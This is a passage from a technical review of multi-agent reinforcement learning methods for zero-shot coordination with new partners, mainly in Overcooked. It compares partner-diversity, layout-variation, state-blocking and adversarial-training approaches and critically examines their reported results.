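The generative model helped most with the FCP population, where it roughly doubled the scores. Liang and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent, but three of their 16 comparisons weren't significant, and the model trained only on human recordings did worse than the clone in Multi-strategy Counter. They also claim that the combined version beats the most competitive alternatives by 60% and 43%. The best agents without a generative model scored 76 and 85, so the combined version improved on them by 20% in Counter Circuit and by 9% in Multi-strategy Counter, where the difference isn't significant ($p=0.43$).

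The trial also reversed the FCP study's main result. The clone-trained agent scored at least twice as much as the FCP agent in both kitchens. Both results may be right, because Liang and colleagues used 24 partners in their FCP population instead of 96, trained their agents for about a tenth as long or less, and had more human games for the clone. FCP may need a large population and a lot of training to outscore an agent that has learned from a decent amount of human data. The ranking of the other methods also varies between trials. MEP scored far above FCP in this trial but ranked below it in Wang and colleagues' trial with people in Counter Circuit.

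CoMeDi scored low in Multi-strategy Counter because none of its partners learned to use tomatoes. When a chef who cooks tomato soup plays with one who cooks onion soup, they can mix the ingredients and leave the kitchen in a state neither can recover from. A candidate partner that cooks tomato soup then does badly in mixed play, so CoMeDi's safeguard against sabotage also excludes a genuine second strategy. The generative model couldn't fix this because it had no games with tomatoes to learn from.

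Since a code can be chosen as well as drawn at random, the same kind of model can also supply deliberately difficult partners.

### Partners described in words

Teiletche and colleagues (October 2026) argue that earlier methods often reward superficial differences between partners. For example, two chefs can take different routes around a kitchen while both only carry onions. The paper's method, PopGen, prompts a language model for partners that a person would describe differently.

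The model reads a description of the game and suggests ways of playing, such as specialising in filling pots. It produces about twice as many suggestions as needed, then picks out and merges the best in response to a second request. Asking for one way of playing at a time produced much less varied suggestions, with an average diversity of 0.45, compared with 0.73 for PopGen.

The model then writes a short program for each suggestion. The same model looks at screenshots and records of test games to decide whether the program plays as described. If it doesn't, a second model suggests changes, for up to five attempts. Writing a program takes about eight seconds, while training a neural partner on a reward written by a language model takes about 48 minutes. From new starting states, the programs matched their descriptions in 66% of games overall and 63% in Overcooked, according to the same language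 model that had written them.

Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with four PopGen partners and compared them with agents trained on other populations. They used a large open kitchen in Overcooked, the task with four landmarks, a foraging game in which agents collect food together, and a hunting game in which they can catch rabbits alone or stags together. In each environment, they tested the agents with four scripted partners that none of the agents had trained with.

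The next table gives each agent's score with its worst test partner, averaged over five runs. The agent in the second row, which the paper calls "self-play", was trained with four separate self-play agents.

| Training partners | Landmarks | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| Self-play agents | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| FCP | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
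| MEP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |

The agents trained with self-play partners or by FCP earned no reward with their worst partner in two of the four tasks. In Overcooked, this happened because their training partners mostly carried onions, so the agents learned to leave that job to their partner. With a test partner that only served soup, neither chef put an onion in a pot. The PopGen agent mostly handled dishes and soup when its partner filled the pots, but filled the pots itself when its partner served.

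The zeros probably make FCP look weaker than it is. When the self-play partners in Overcooked played with copies of themselves, serving soup made up 0% of the jobs they completed, so they had hardly learned the game. The final agents trained for four million timesteps, whereas Strouse and colleagues used a billion. A result from half-trained partners that mainly carried onions is weak evidence of what fully trained partners would have achieved.

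PopGen's lead is also uneven. Its worst score in the landmark task is practically the same as CoMeDi's. In Overcooked, the standard deviation of its worst score across runs was 44.6, larger than the average of 31.2. The PopGen agent had the highest average there (121, against 86 for CoMeDi), but mainly because it earned 341 with one partner that filled the pots and started the cooking. With both partners that served soup, it earned 53, while CoMeDi earned 141 and 112. (These scores include rewards for intermediate steps, so they don't translate directly into soups.)

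### Does more diversity help?

Teiletche and colleagues tested this by training agents in Overcooked with one to eight different partners. They kept every population at eight by adding copies where necessary, and they kept the amount of training the same. With one or two different partners, every agent scored about zero with its worst test partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst test partner rose sharply, to as much as 39. Adding a fourth partner raised the average score across all test partners by 34%, and the gains levelled off beyond four.

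They measure diversity by comparing the partners' written descriptions. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers $e_k$ of length 1, such that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The diversity of the population is the average distance between them:

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<\ell}\sqrt{2\,(1-e_k^\top e_\ell)}$$

It rose from 0 with one partner to 0.51 with four, then stayed about the same with more. Their explanation is that a larger population is more likely to include a partner who plays like the test partner, so the agent has already learned to complement that way of playing.

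Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion in the *ToM4AI 2026* workshop proceedings, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). The population they built was the most diverse of five Overcooked populations by their main measure, but the agent trained with it did worst.

The method uses a quality diversity search, which looks for many kinds of good solutions. It divides the possible ways of playing into 1,000 cells according to how many onions and dishes the chefs pick up and how many ingredients they put in pots. For each cell, it tries to find the team with the highest score. The search begins with one trained agent and changes only the last layer of its network.

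To measure diversity, Hedayatian and colleagues count how often each event happens in a team's games, which makes each team a point in a space with one dimension per event. They then calculate roughly how much space the points occupy:

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log(\lambda_i+\varepsilon)$$

where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_5$ are the variances in the five directions in which the points spread out most, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents the logarithm of zero. They also measured how much the teams varied in skill.

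Three agents were trained with each population and tested in six kitchens with partners from ZSC-Eval. One population comes from TrajeDi, which rewards partners for producing different sequences of states and actions.

| Population | Variety of events | Variety of skill | Cost of swapping partners | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
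| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Quality diversity | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The rank correlation between variety of events and score is −0.4. MEP had the least varied events, even less varied than those of FCP, which doesn't reward variety. This fits the coin-tossing problem with MEP's entropy bonus, yet MEP's agents had the second-highest score.

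Hedayatian and colleagues think that a population helps if it teaches the agent to work out what its partner is like. To test this, they replaced the agent's partner with another training partner halfway through a game. If the agent has formed an expectation of the first partner, the swap should lower its score. The HSP-trained agent had the largest drop in score, and it also scored highest with new partners. The swap didn't lower the score of the agent trained with the quality diversity population, which suggests that this agent played the same way with everyone. The rank correlation between the drop in score from swapping and the score with new partners is 0.7.

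Five populations are too few to establish this explanation. A random ordering would give a correlation of at least 0.7 about one time in nine. The swap test also measures more than expectations about the partner. After a swap, the new partner has to continue from a situation that another player created, which could lower the score even if the agent paid no attention to its partner. HSP also has an advantage on ZSC-Eval, which builds its test partners in much the same way that HSP builds its training partners.

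The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Teiletche and colleagues started with no diversity and found that adding a few different partners helped a lot, after which results leveled off. Hedayatian and colleagues compared populations that already had plenty of variety. Both findings would fit a curve that rises steeply, flattens and eventually falls. Four partners may have been enough in the PopGen study because its four test partners differed mainly in whether they filled pots or served soup. People differ in many more ways, and for FCP with the human proxy, the gains continued up to 32 self-play agents.

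Partner skill is probably also part of the explanation. The quality diversity population varied far less in skill than the others because the search looked for the highest-scoring team in every cell. FCP's agents lost more than half their score with the human proxy when they trained without less skilled partners, and ZSC-Eval's tests include such partners. The quality diversity agent may have failed because it trained with too few of them, however varied the events were.

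Unlike ZSC-Eval's comparison of best responses, neither measure shows whether two partners require different behaviour from the agent. A partner who picks up six onions counts as different from one who picks up nine, even if the agent should do the same jobs with both. The distance between two written descriptions also doesn't show whether the programs play as described.

Too many partners could also make learning harder. Hedayatian and colleagues trained each agent for 50 million timesteps, or 125,000 games of 400 timesteps. With 36 equally likely partners, that is about 3,500 games each, but with 1,000 it would be 125. An agent that can't learn to distinguish its partners in that time may do best in training by using one compromise routine with all of them, as the quality diversity agent seems to have done. This may also be why Knott and colleagues' agents gained from training with 20 similar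 clones but not with 20 very different planners.

The evidence supports adding partners who vary in skill and who need different things from the agent, but not maximising whichever measure of diversity is easiest to calculate. To settle the dispute, an experimenter could draw several populations of the same size and mix of skill from one large pool, so that they differed only in how much the best responses to their members vary. The experimenter would then test the agents trained with each population on partners from an unrelated source, preferably people.

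## Training in varied starting states and layouts

An agent that trains with many partners usually still does so in only one kitchen layout. It can learn a fixed sequence of moves, such as walking three tiles left and pressing "interact", which fails if the pot is in a different place or someone stands in the way. If the layout changes from game to game, the agent can't rely on memorised routes and has to learn rules about pots, onions and the other chef. These rules may also work with a new partner.

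Varying only the starting state is a smaller change than varying the layout. It narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play performance for Gessler and colleagues, and starting from states in recorded human games helped Knott and colleagues' agents handle unusual states. When the layout varies, the agent also can't rely on the pots being in the same place.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) first tried this in a small game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a five-by-five grid with two goals. They lose a point for every step and earn 3 points for every step in which they occupy different goals. In the fixed version, both goals are equally far from both agents, so self-play agents need a convention for which agent takes which goal.

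Jha and colleagues trained agents by self-play with random goals and starting positions, then paired agents from different runs in a fixed version of the task that they had kept out of training. These agents scored 0.931, where perfect play scores 0.955. Agents trained by self-play in the fixed version did badly when paired with each other. Agents trained in the fixed version with a varied population did better, but they failed when the goals moved.

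Random positions probably help because they often make it clear which agent should go to which goal. An agent next to the upper goal should take it, whatever its partner is used to. The benefit shrank when Jha and colleagues added a second pair of goals, which doubled the number of rewarded arrangements to four. In the fixed version of this harder game, agents trained with random positions scored 0.40 with new partners, compared with 0.25 for the population method and 0.08 for ordinary self-play.

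### Self-play across generated kitchens

Jha and colleagues call their method Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC). It looks for the policy that does best with a copy of itself, averaged over a distribution $\mathcal{M}$ of kitchens:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\left[J_m(\pi,\pi)\right]$$

Here $J_m$ is the expected return in kitchen $m$. Population methods average over partners in one kitchen, while CEC averages over kitchens with one partner. A program generates the kitchens like this:

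1. Take the walls of one of the five original layouts and remove everything else.
2. Put an onion dispenser, a stack of dishes, a pot and a serving area on walls that a chef can reach.
3. Add a second set of these objects on other free walls.
4. Place the chefs at random. If a wall divides the kitchen, put one chef on each side.
5. Rotate half of the kitchens by 90 degrees.
6. Start again if the objects are all in the same places as in a test kitchen.

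The second and fourth steps are there to make sure the chefs can cook and deliver soup. The program can produce up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ different kitchens. Each agent trained for three billion timesteps.

Jha and colleagues tested the agents in the original five kitchens and in 100 newly generated ones. On average over the original five, CEC had better cross-play scores than self-play, FCP and E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training), even though the agents trained by those three methods had practised in each of these kitchens and the CEC agents had not. E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner makes some random moves and the agent learns to predict what its partner will do. In the 100 generated kitchens, the FCP and E3T agents scored zero. Training CEC for another 100 million timesteps in one of the original kitchens improved its score there but lowered its score in the generated ones.

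The original kitchens were not entirely new to CEC, because its training kitchens had the same walls and the program rejected a kitchen only if all its objects matched those in an original kitchen. CEC agents could also score well in cross-play because they share a habit, such as always walking clockwise. To check this, Jha and colleagues paired them with agents trained by other methods. CEC did about as well in these pairings as population-based training, which makes a shared habit unlikely. This result is weaker than the one in ordinary cross-play, where CEC led.

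They then recruited 80 people, half of whom played in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. Teams with a CEC agent scored higher than teams with an FCP agent ($p<0.001$), although only the FCP agent had trained in the test kitchen. Teams with an E3T agent scored higher still. But people rated CEC better than E3T on qualities such as adapting to them and being less frustrating, and they rated the version of CEC with extra training in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T ($p<0.01$).

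CEC agents also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents have learned a general habit of getting out of the way, which sometimes lowers the score. But an agent that does less work has fewer chances to collide, so collisions per soup would be a fairer measure.

### Adding varied partners

Jha and colleagues tried to combine varied kitchens with more varied partners by adding E3T's partly random partner to CEC, but the average cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. After the same number of timesteps, these agents earned about half as much reward in training as ordinary CEC agents, so they may have needed a larger network or more training.

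Zhang and colleagues made the combination work with Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which applies FCP's method to generated kitchens. The partners first train by CEC, and a new agent then trains with six of them and their earlier versions.

Each partner has only ever practised with itself, so nothing pushes the partners towards a common convention. In Coordination Ring, for example, some partners with an onion in the bottom left corner tend to go up and start a clockwise circuit, while others tend to go right and start an anticlockwise one. To measure such differences, Zhang and colleagues compare the partners' action probabilities in the same states. For $N$ partners, the diversity in a state is

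$$\mathcal{H}(\bar\pi)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{H}(\pi_i)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy and $\bar\pi$ the partners' average policy, as in MEP's bonus. The second term removes the credit that MEP gives to identical partners for acting at random. Two partners that both toss a coin between left and right therefore get $\ln2-\ln2=0$. These are the results over all five kitchens, with eight partners per method:

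| Partner population | Average diversity | Diversity of the most similar pair |
|---|---|---|
| CECP | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| FCP | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| MEP | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

CECP's partners are about as varied as FCP's and less varied than MEP's or CoMeDi's. Any advantage CECP has over these methods therefore probably comes from the varied kitchens or from its other new part, a prediction task.

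During training, the new agent also has to predict the next state of the kitchen from its memory of the game and its own next action. The next state depends on the partner's action too. To predict that a pot will contain another onion, for example, the network has to expect the partner to put one in. Training subtracts the prediction error from the agent's objective:

$$J-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a^c_t)\right]$$

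Here $z_t$ is the network's summary of the game so far, $a^c_t$ is the agent's action, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the prediction task. Without this task, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

The trained agent adjusts to its partner's skill in at least some situations. In one state in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions and the nearer pot on the right holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot, presumably because the partner will probably add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it is more likely to complete the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

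Zhang and colleagues compared CECP with CEC, self-play, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. In cross-play, CECP had the highest average score in the original five kitchens, even though every method except CECP and CEC had trained there. It also did better than CEC in 100 other generated kitchens, where the methods that train in one kitchen failed. With human proxies, CECP again had the highest average score in the original five kitchens.

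Seventy-three people aged 19 to 72 took part in the human trial. Each played in one layout, either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and completed one game of 200 timesteps with each of six agents, in random order. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five (FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE and CEC). Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way.

The trial didn't include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in Jha and colleagues' trial, so it is unclear whether CECP is better than E3T in a familiar kitchen. CECP also used much more training than CEC. CECP and its six partners each trained for three billion timesteps, while CEC trained for three billion in total, and its scores were still rising when it stopped. Some of CECP's lead might disappear if CEC trained for longer.

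### New partners in entirely new kitchens

The tests of CEC and CECP use kitchens from the same generator as the training. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder test. Agents can train in any number of generated kitchens, but the generator doesn't use the test kitchens' wall layouts. It places up to 15 walls and one or two of each object, and doesn't check whether agents can cook in the resulting kitchen.

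The benchmark supports unsupervised environment design, in which a program chooses training kitchens to suit the agent's progress. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried three such methods and a random generator, with about 400 million timesteps of training each. They also trained an agent directly in the original five kitchens to show what was possible. The table gives the average self-play scores for the best of three network designs:

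| Choice of training kitchens | Original five kitchens | 32 other kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| Replaying selected earlier kitchens (PLR) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Editing earlier kitchens (ACCEL) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A network that learns to design kitchens (PAIRED) | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| The original five themselves | 216.8 | – |

Even the best method averaged less than one soup per game in the original five kitchens. It had some success in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages but failed in the more complex layouts. These scores don't involve new partners. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested the PAIRED agent with partners from FCP and MEP populations, it often did only slightly better than an agent that moved at random.

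About a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible to solve, and many others required long detours, so the agents spent much of their training in kitchens where they could learn little. They also trained for less than a seventh as long as CEC agents. The benchmark therefore shows that these methods failed under these conditions, but they might succeed with a better generator and more training.

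Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained CEC and tested it in the 32 other kitchens, most of which are mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of a simple square room. It scored 0.46, or about one soup in 43 games. They conclude that CEC agents learn strategies tied to the original five layouts. That may be right, since the walls in CEC's training come only from those layouts, but the score is surprisingly low for simple rooms. A technical mismatch could have contributed, as Kang and colleagues left CEC out of one comparison because its agents encode the kitchen differently from the others. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and it should be repeated with CECP as well.

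### Choosing which kitchens to practise in

You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, choose the kitchen and the partner together. They generated 6,000 small kitchens and used a path-finding program to check that the chefs could reach the objects. The partners are earlier versions of the agent, frozen at intervals during training. For each partner, the method keeps a list of up to 1,000 kitchens in which the pair scored worst. It then favours the partner whose list contains the lowest score:

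$$\arg\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{m\in\Lambda(\pi')}J_m(\pi,\pi')$$

where $\Lambda(\pi')$ is partner $\pi'$'s list. From this list, it tends to pick kitchens with low scores. It also tries out new kitchens so that the lists stay up to date.

Most earlier methods choose kitchens by regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. In theory, this is better than choosing the kitchens where the agent scores lowest. Suppose an agent scores 40 in a kitchen where the maximum is 40, and 60 in a kitchen where the maximum is 200. Choosing by low score would return it to the first kitchen, where it has nothing left to learn, while choosing by regret would send it to the second. But the best possible score in a new kitchen is unknown, so these methods have to estimate regret, and the estimates seem to work badly here.

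You et al. changed two methods to use low scores instead of estimated regret, and both then did better with a human proxy in all five test kitchens. In cross-play, the regret-based methods did worse than random selection, as PLR and ACCEL did in Ruhdorfer et al.'s results.

In a trial with 20 students, the agent trained by You and colleagues scored higher than the three alternatives in four unseen kitchens but not in the fifth and hardest. They acknowledge that choosing kitchens with low scores can select ones that are too hard to learn from, and that earlier versions of one agent aren't very varied partners. They didn't compare their agent with CEC or with the usual population methods, so the trial mainly supports their way of choosing kitchens over other ways.

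### Blocking states in a single kitchen

State blocking gets some of the same variety without changing the layout. Kang and colleagues train a partner that loses points for coming close to a chosen state, such as a chef carrying an onion through a particular corridor. The partner has to find another way to make soup, much as it would if somebody had put a counter there. Its reward is

$$\tilde R=R-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s\in\tilde{\mathcal{S}}}\frac{1}{\lVert s'-\tilde s\rVert+\varepsilon}$$

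where $R$ is the game's reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ is the set of blocked states, usually just one. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Only the partner knows which states are blocked. The agent trains on the ordinary reward, partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself. It therefore meets partners who avoid one corridor in one game and another in the next, and has to work around them.

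Some states are essential, such as the one where a chef picks up a dish, and a partner that avoids them is nearly useless. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate the reward lost by blocking a state, $\Delta V$, and choose states to block with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta V}$. Training starts with $\beta=0$, where every state is equally likely to be chosen, and ends with $\beta=1$, where a state with $\Delta V=1$ is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with $\Delta V=3$.

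In the task where four agents have to reach four different goals, state blocking raised the cross-play score from 77 with self-play to 957. The next best method, FCP, scored 236. These are the cross-play scores in Overcooked:

| Layout | Self-play | FCP | CEC | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
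| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 251 | 493 |

State blocking also uses E3T's random actions and action prediction, but these explain little of its success. Without the partners that avoid blocked states, its score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38, the same as E3T's. In a trial where 40 people played in all five kitchens, state blocking had the highest score in every kitchen.

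The size of state blocking's lead is less certain, because Kang and colleagues chose its penalty and number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, using cross-play results, and didn't tune the other methods this way. State blocking also trains a separate agent for each kitchen, and they didn't test these agents in other kitchens.

### Varied layouts and varied partners

Jha and colleagues argue that training in varied kitchens can prepare an agent for new partners better than training with varied partners. But in Kang and colleagues' study, CEC did worse than FCP in four of the five kitchens. The FCP agents had the advantage of training in the test kitchen in both studies, so this can't explain the disagreement. Differences in implementation and training may explain it, but neither study establishes the cause.

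A more basic reason to doubt that varied layouts are enough is that a rule can work in every layout and still be a convention that new partners may not share. Training in more layouts doesn't teach an agent which convention a new partner will follow. In Zhang and colleagues' foraging task, where both agents have to choose the same goal, one pair might always go to the goal nearest the first agent and another to the goal nearest the second. Both rules work wherever the goals are, but agents from different pairs can choose different goals. With new partners and new goal positions, CEC earned about half as much as CECP.

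In Hanabi, too, varied starting states do not ensure that agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Every game starts with a newly shuffled deck, yet self-play agents still develop hints that partners they have not trained with misunderstand.

Varied layouts and varied partners therefore seem to solve different problems. New layouts keep an agent from relying on fixed positions, and new partners prepare it for choices that remain arbitrary in any layout. CECP's results support using both, although a comparison with equal total training would provide stronger evidence.

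Varied layouts may also look more useful in these kitchens than they would be elsewhere. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the original five layouts offer only onions and one recipe, so an agent is uncertain only about where its partner will go. CEC's generated kitchens also offer only onions. An agent that has learned to keep out of the way can do well there, but it may not help a partner who wants to cook something else.

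Whether CEC or state blocking takes less computing time depends on how many kitchens the agent has to work in. Kang and colleagues measured 44 hours and 15 minutes for one CEC agent, compared with about two and a half hours per kitchen for state blocking. At those rates, CEC takes less time from about the nineteenth kitchen onward, provided that it works well enough in all of them. CECP takes several times as much computation as CEC because it also trains the partners. Zhang and colleagues needed about a day on a cluster of graphics processors for each of CECP's two stages.

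All these methods need a fast simulator, and CEC also needs an easy way to generate many suitable layouts. A kitchen in Overcooked is a small grid, and a simple program can check whether the task can be completed in it. Jha and colleagues could simulate up to ten million timesteps a minute on one graphics processor. Training a household robot this way would require realistic models of many homes, and automatically checking that a person and a robot could do the job in each home would be much harder. The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge shows that agents may learn little if the layout generator is poor.

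Varied starting states and state blocking are more practical if a developer has only one simulated environment, because both can use states from the agents' own games. They can prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners and situations in that environment, but there is no evidence yet that they prepare it for a new environment.

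## Training against difficult partners

An agent trained with randomly chosen partners plays many games with partners it already handles well. Adversarial training adds a second learner, the adversary, which looks for partners the agent does badly with. As the agent improves, the adversary has to find new weaknesses.

### A partner that blocks the counter

The simplest version trains the agent's policy $\pi_c$ against the most harmful partner policy $\pi_a$:

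$$\max_{\pi_c}\min_{\pi_a}J(\pi_c,\pi_a)$$

Training against an adversary makes sense in a competitive game, where a real opponent also tries to win. When the players share a score, the adversary can succeed much more easily, by standing in front of the serving area for the whole game, or by standing still in a kitchen like Forced Coordination, where neither chef can serve a soup alone. The score is then zero whatever the agent does. Reinforcement learning favours actions that led to better results than others, so the agent learns nothing from games that all end with the same score.

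An adversary that can only make small changes to a familiar partner's moves is too weak, because it will never walk round the kitchen in the opposite direction, as a stranger might. Each method therefore needs a restriction on the adversary that rules out pointless sabotage but still allows the kinds of partner the agent will meet.

### Teammates that fail or turn hostile

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, restrict how far each action can change. Their method, M3DDPG, extends MADDPG, in which a critic estimates agent $i$'s future reward $Q_i$ from everybody's actions. Each agent maximises its return on the assumption that all the others do as much harm as possible:

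$$\max_{\pi^i}\;\min_{a_{j\neq i}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a^1_t,\dots,a^N_t)\right]$$

Finding the worst actions exactly would require a separate optimisation at every update. M3DDPG instead shifts each of the other agents' actions by one small step in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate fastest:

$$\hat\epsilon_j=-\alpha\,\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial a_j}$$

Suppose a teammate's action is a single number and the slope is 2. With $\alpha=0.1$, the action changes by −0.2, and the estimated reward falls by about 0.4. If $\alpha$ is too small, the agent prepares for a change far milder than the worst case. If it is too large, the slope no longer predicts the critic's estimate well, and the agents may fail to learn good policies.

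This restriction suits small errors in continuous control, such as a motor that pushes slightly too hard. It doesn't suit the kitchen, where the action "interact" has no slightly different version. Li, Wu and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four games that mix cooperation and competition, and report that it significantly outperformed existing methods. *ROMAX* (2021), which introduces a rival method, is less favourable to M3DDPG. In one of its games, M3DDPG's combined score for playing both sides was −1.55, slightly worse than MADDPG's −1.46. Both comparisons involve opponents, so they provide little evidence about cooperation with an unfamiliar teammate.

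A team that trains against one attacker may learn a defence that works only against that attacker, so ROMANCE evolves a population of attackers. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one part of the attackers' objective as lowering the team's return and another as making the attackers differ from each other. For example, an attacker that freezes counts as different from one that runs away. The difference is measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Zhang and colleagues used with equal weights to compare kitchen partners.

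ROMANCE is still a standard comparison. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with ROMANCE and with teams trained under simpler disturbances, such as a 30% chance that a randomly chosen agent makes a random move. Training with random moves is a sensible control because Lin and colleagues found that a player acting at random did most of the damage that a deliberately harmful one did.

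### Working out whether a teammate has turned

An agent that always prepares for the worst may make too little use of a good teammate. Suppose an attacker controls the teammate in one game out of ten. Relying on the teammate earns the agent 10 points if the teammate is loyal and nothing if the attacker controls it, while working alone earns 6 points either way.

| What the agent assumes | What it does | Score with a loyal teammate | Score with a hostile teammate |
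|---|---|---|---|
| The teammate is always hostile | Works alone | 6 | 6 |
| The teammate is hostile with a fixed probability of 10% | Relies on the teammate | 10 | 0 |
| The probability depends on what the teammate does | Relies on the teammate until it seems hostile | 10 or a little less | A little less than 6 |

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced EIR-MAPPO, a method of the third kind. Each game begins with a hidden type $\theta$, which records whether each agent is loyal (0) or hostile (1). An attacker can choose any actions for a hostile agent, but it controls only one agent and can't switch to another during the game. EIR-MAPPO therefore limits the number of hostile agents, whereas M3DDPG limits the size of the change.

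The other agents don't know the type. From its history $H$ of observations and actions, each works out a belief $p(\theta\mid H)$ by Bayes' rule. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\right],\qquad V_\theta(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^tR(s_t,\bar a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's policy and $\bar a_t$ is the team's joint action after the attacker has replaced the hostile agent's part. Earlier methods that allow for uncertain attackers use the fixed prior $p(\theta)$ instead of the belief.

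In the example, relying on the teammate is worse than working alone once the probability that the teammate is hostile passes 40%. If a loyal teammate stands still in 10% of timesteps and a hostile one in 80%, each timestep in which the teammate stands still multiplies the odds that it is hostile by eight. The probability rises from 10% to 47% after one such timestep, 88% after two and 98% after three. The agent would switch to working alone after the first, and switch back if the teammate soon started working again.

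Li, Guo and colleagues prove that as a game continues indefinitely, the belief converges to the true type, and the policy then does at least as well against the worst attacker as a policy based on the prior. But real games end, and an attacker could behave loyally until a critical moment, in which case the belief would not identify it beforehand.

They tested the method in a matrix game, a food-gathering game and *StarCraft II*. They report that it beat existing methods by large margins when teammates were hostile or acted at random, when an attacker changed the agents' observations, and when the attacks came from another team's training.

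Most human partners fit neither type, because they neither follow the trained policy nor try to do harm. For example, a person may walk anticlockwise in a kitchen where the agent expects clockwise. An agent limited to these two types may classify this person as hostile and stop relying on them. Li, Guo and colleagues themselves distinguish their problem from ad hoc teamwork, in which partners share a goal.

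### Awkward but cooperative partners

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, look for partners who are difficult for the agent but can still cook. Their method, GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training), takes a generative model of partners like GAMMA's, trained on games between agents from a MEP population. They freeze the model, so the adversary can only choose which of its partners to use:

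1. Draw a random code $z$ of 16 numbers.
2. Let the adversary turn it into another code, $z'$.
3. Let the model play the partner described by $z'$, once with a copy of itself and once with the agent.
4. Reward the adversary for the difference between the two scores, and the agent for its own score with the partner.

The difference is an estimate of regret, the gap between what was possible with the partner and what the agent achieved. The objective is

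$$\min_{\pi_c}\max_{\pi_a}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[J(\pi_p,\pi_p)-J(\pi_p,\pi_c)\big]$$

where $\pi_p$ is the partner that the frozen model produces from the adversary's code $\pi_a(z)$. The agent can't change the first score, so for the agent, minimising regret with a given partner means earning as much as possible with that partner. Regret only affects which partners it trains with.

An invented example shows why the choice matters:

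| Partner | Score with a copy of itself | Score with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the agent's routine | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Has a different routine | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sabotages anyone who doesn't know its secret signal | 200 | 0 | 200 |

An adversary that minimised the agent's score would rate the last two partners equally. One that maximised regret would reject the partner in the corner, because nobody could have scored with it, but would rate the saboteur highest. CoMeDi's mixed play is meant to discourage such saboteurs, which recognise their own copies by a "handshake", a move that only a copy would answer correctly. GOAT avoids them because the adversary can't alter the generative model, which was trained only on games between partners who were trying to cooperate.

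Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether regret matters by rewarding the adversary for lowering the score instead. That adversary kept returning to one group of codes, including one that produced a partner standing still in a corner. With regret, the adversary moved from one group to another during training, presumably because the agent learned to handle each in turn. The agent trained with regret also scored higher with a human proxy in Multi-strategy Counter. GOAT needs both the frozen model and regret, because the frozen model can still produce a useless partner, such as the one in the corner.

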